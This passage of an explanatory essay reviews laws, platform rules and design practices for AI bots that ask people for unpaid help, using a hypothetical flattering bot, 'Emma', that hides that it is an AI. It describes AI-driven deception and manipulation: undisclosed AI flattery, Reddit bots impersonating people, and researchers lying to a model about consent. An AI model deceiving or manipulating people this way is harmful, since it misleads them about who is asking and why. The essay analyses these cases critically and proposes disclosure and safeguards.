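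The state's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is an AI. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law would matter for a companion app that asks lonely users for favours, but disclosure wouldn't stop the app from pleading with them. Most users of such apps already know they are talking to an AI.

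The Federal Trade Commission Act, which applies across the United States, is broader. Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The commission calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. This can cover a false reason as well as a false identity. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. But individuals can't sue under the Act, so they depend on the commission to take up their case.

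### A flattering bot and a birdwatcher

Suppose a company sells software that identifies birds. It runs a social media account called Emma, which comments on a hobbyist's photographs: "You have an amazing eye for warblers! Could you tell me what these twenty are?" The hobbyist spends ten minutes labelling them. Emma's comments are generated by a language model, which sends the same message to thousands of birdwatchers, and nothing on the account mentions a machine or the company.

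| Rule | Does Emma break it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, if the hobbyist is in the EU | Nobody told them that Emma is an AI, and it isn't obvious |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | The technique is deceptive, but ten minutes is hardly significant harm |
| EU consumer law | Probably not | The company isn't selling the hobbyist anything |
| EU data protection law | Possibly | The company needs a legal basis for using the hobbyist's data, and must explain the use |
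| California bot law | No | There is no purchase, sale or vote |
| California companion law | Probably not | Emma doesn't keep up a relationship |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Arguable | Emma misleads people, but a volunteer may not count as a consumer |

In Europe, the company can comply with Article 50 by adding a line saying that Emma is an AI. It can keep the compliment, which Emma gives to everyone, and it doesn't have to explain what the labels are for, unless data protection law or the Commission's advice on agents requires more. In California, the company may not even have to say that Emma is an AI.

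The gap exists because these laws mostly protect money, votes and health, and Emma takes only time. Each person loses little, but if 100,000 birdwatchers spend ten minutes each, the company gets more than 16,000 hours of work, which would cost $200,000 at the $12 an hour that Park and colleagues paid their workers. Article 5 mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to add these minutes together. That would be a bold argument, because most of the birdwatchers may have enjoyed the task, and some would have done it for a company that asked honestly.

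Any commercial system that asks for unpaid help could be required to name the company and say what the help is for. The birdwatcher could then decide whether to work for free, and no one would have to prove harm or agree on a definition of manipulation. This would be a better remedy than a ban on all flattery, which would be absurd, or a lawsuit, since courts would be reluctant to hear a case over ten minutes of someone's time.

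### Platform and developer rules

Platforms can act against a bot without showing that anyone suffered a loss. Reddit forbids misleading impersonation and requires users to follow each forum's rules, so the Zurich accounts broke its rules as soon as they claimed to be people they weren't. Reddit caught most of those accounts before the researchers revealed them, according to Research Live. But it missed others for months, and those were enough to complete the experiment.

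X's long-standing automation rules address unsolicited requests more directly. They forbid automated replies to people chosen only because they used a certain keyword. Bots that reply to many people must have some sign that the recipients want to hear from them, and must let them opt out. The Twitter bots that looked for people who had written "corruption" would probably break these rules, even though they were honest about being bots. The rules protect people from being bothered, but they also exclude some of the requests that are most open about who is asking and why.

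Companies that develop language models also set rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, instructs them not to tell even white lies and to treat it as a warning sign if they would be uncomfortable being open about how they are influencing someone. A model that followed these instructions would not claim in its own voice to love visiting statues. Unlike the AI Act, these rules do not depend on significant harm.

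Such rules are hard to enforce when an operator lies to the model. According to iAfrica, the Zurich researchers falsely told the model that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. A model can't easily check such a claim. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, but not if the customer runs a downloadable model on its own computers.

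### Design practices

An operator that wants to do more than the law requires could have Emma write this instead: "I'm an AI run by a company that sells bird-identification software. Could you name the bird in this photo? We'd use your answer to improve the software. If you'd rather not, just ignore this and I won't ask again." The message states who is asking, who benefits and what the answer is for, and it makes refusal easy. Researchers have tested some of these elements, but seldom in a request from a machine.

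| Practice | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a machine is asking | The 2022 Instagram study | No detectable change in replies |
| State the purpose and method | The British chatbot experiment of 2026 | Halved the shift in people's opinions |
| Name who benefits | Requests for tags on MovieLens | More people complied when the request named a beneficiary |
| Give people words for refusing | Two experiments on requests between people | People felt freer to decide |
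| Let people opt out | SuggestBot's recommendations on Wikipedia | Only one person did |
| Limit repeat requests | No comparison of different limits | Exercise reminders worked less well the more people received |
| Explain afterwards and offer withdrawal | Used in 2022, but not compared with doing nothing | Unknown |
| Record the tactic used | None | Unknown |

Emma's new message won't necessarily halve the replies, because it reveals only an ordinary commercial purpose, while the British notice revealed orders to hide a persuasive aim. The MovieLens result is more encouraging, but its users already knew and liked the site. A company would have to run its own test to find out how many birdwatchers would help if it were open about its purpose. Even a low number would be useful, because it would show what they are willing to give.

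A sensible starting limit is one request per person, with no reminder. Silence should count as a refusal, because people shouldn't have to write back to be left alone. The operator therefore needs a do-not-contact list, which should contain only account names. Savage and colleagues propose that platforms tell each bot whom other bots have approached. This would extend the protection to requests from different operators, but no one has tested it. The operator should also tell the people who manage a forum or community about the plan before sending the first message. They may know of harms the operator hasn't considered, and they can refuse on behalf of members who would never see a consent form.

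For each request, the operator should log the exact wording, the tactic, the facts about the person that influenced the choice, and whether the person replied, refused or complained. This is easy with a contextual bandit, but when a language model both picks the tactic and writes the message, the operator can have a second model label the tactic afterwards and check a sample by hand. With this log, an auditor can compare how the system treats different groups, and the operator can give an accurate answer to anyone who asks why they received a message. Because the log also records what persuades each person, the operator should keep it away from the system that writes the requests and delete it after the checks.
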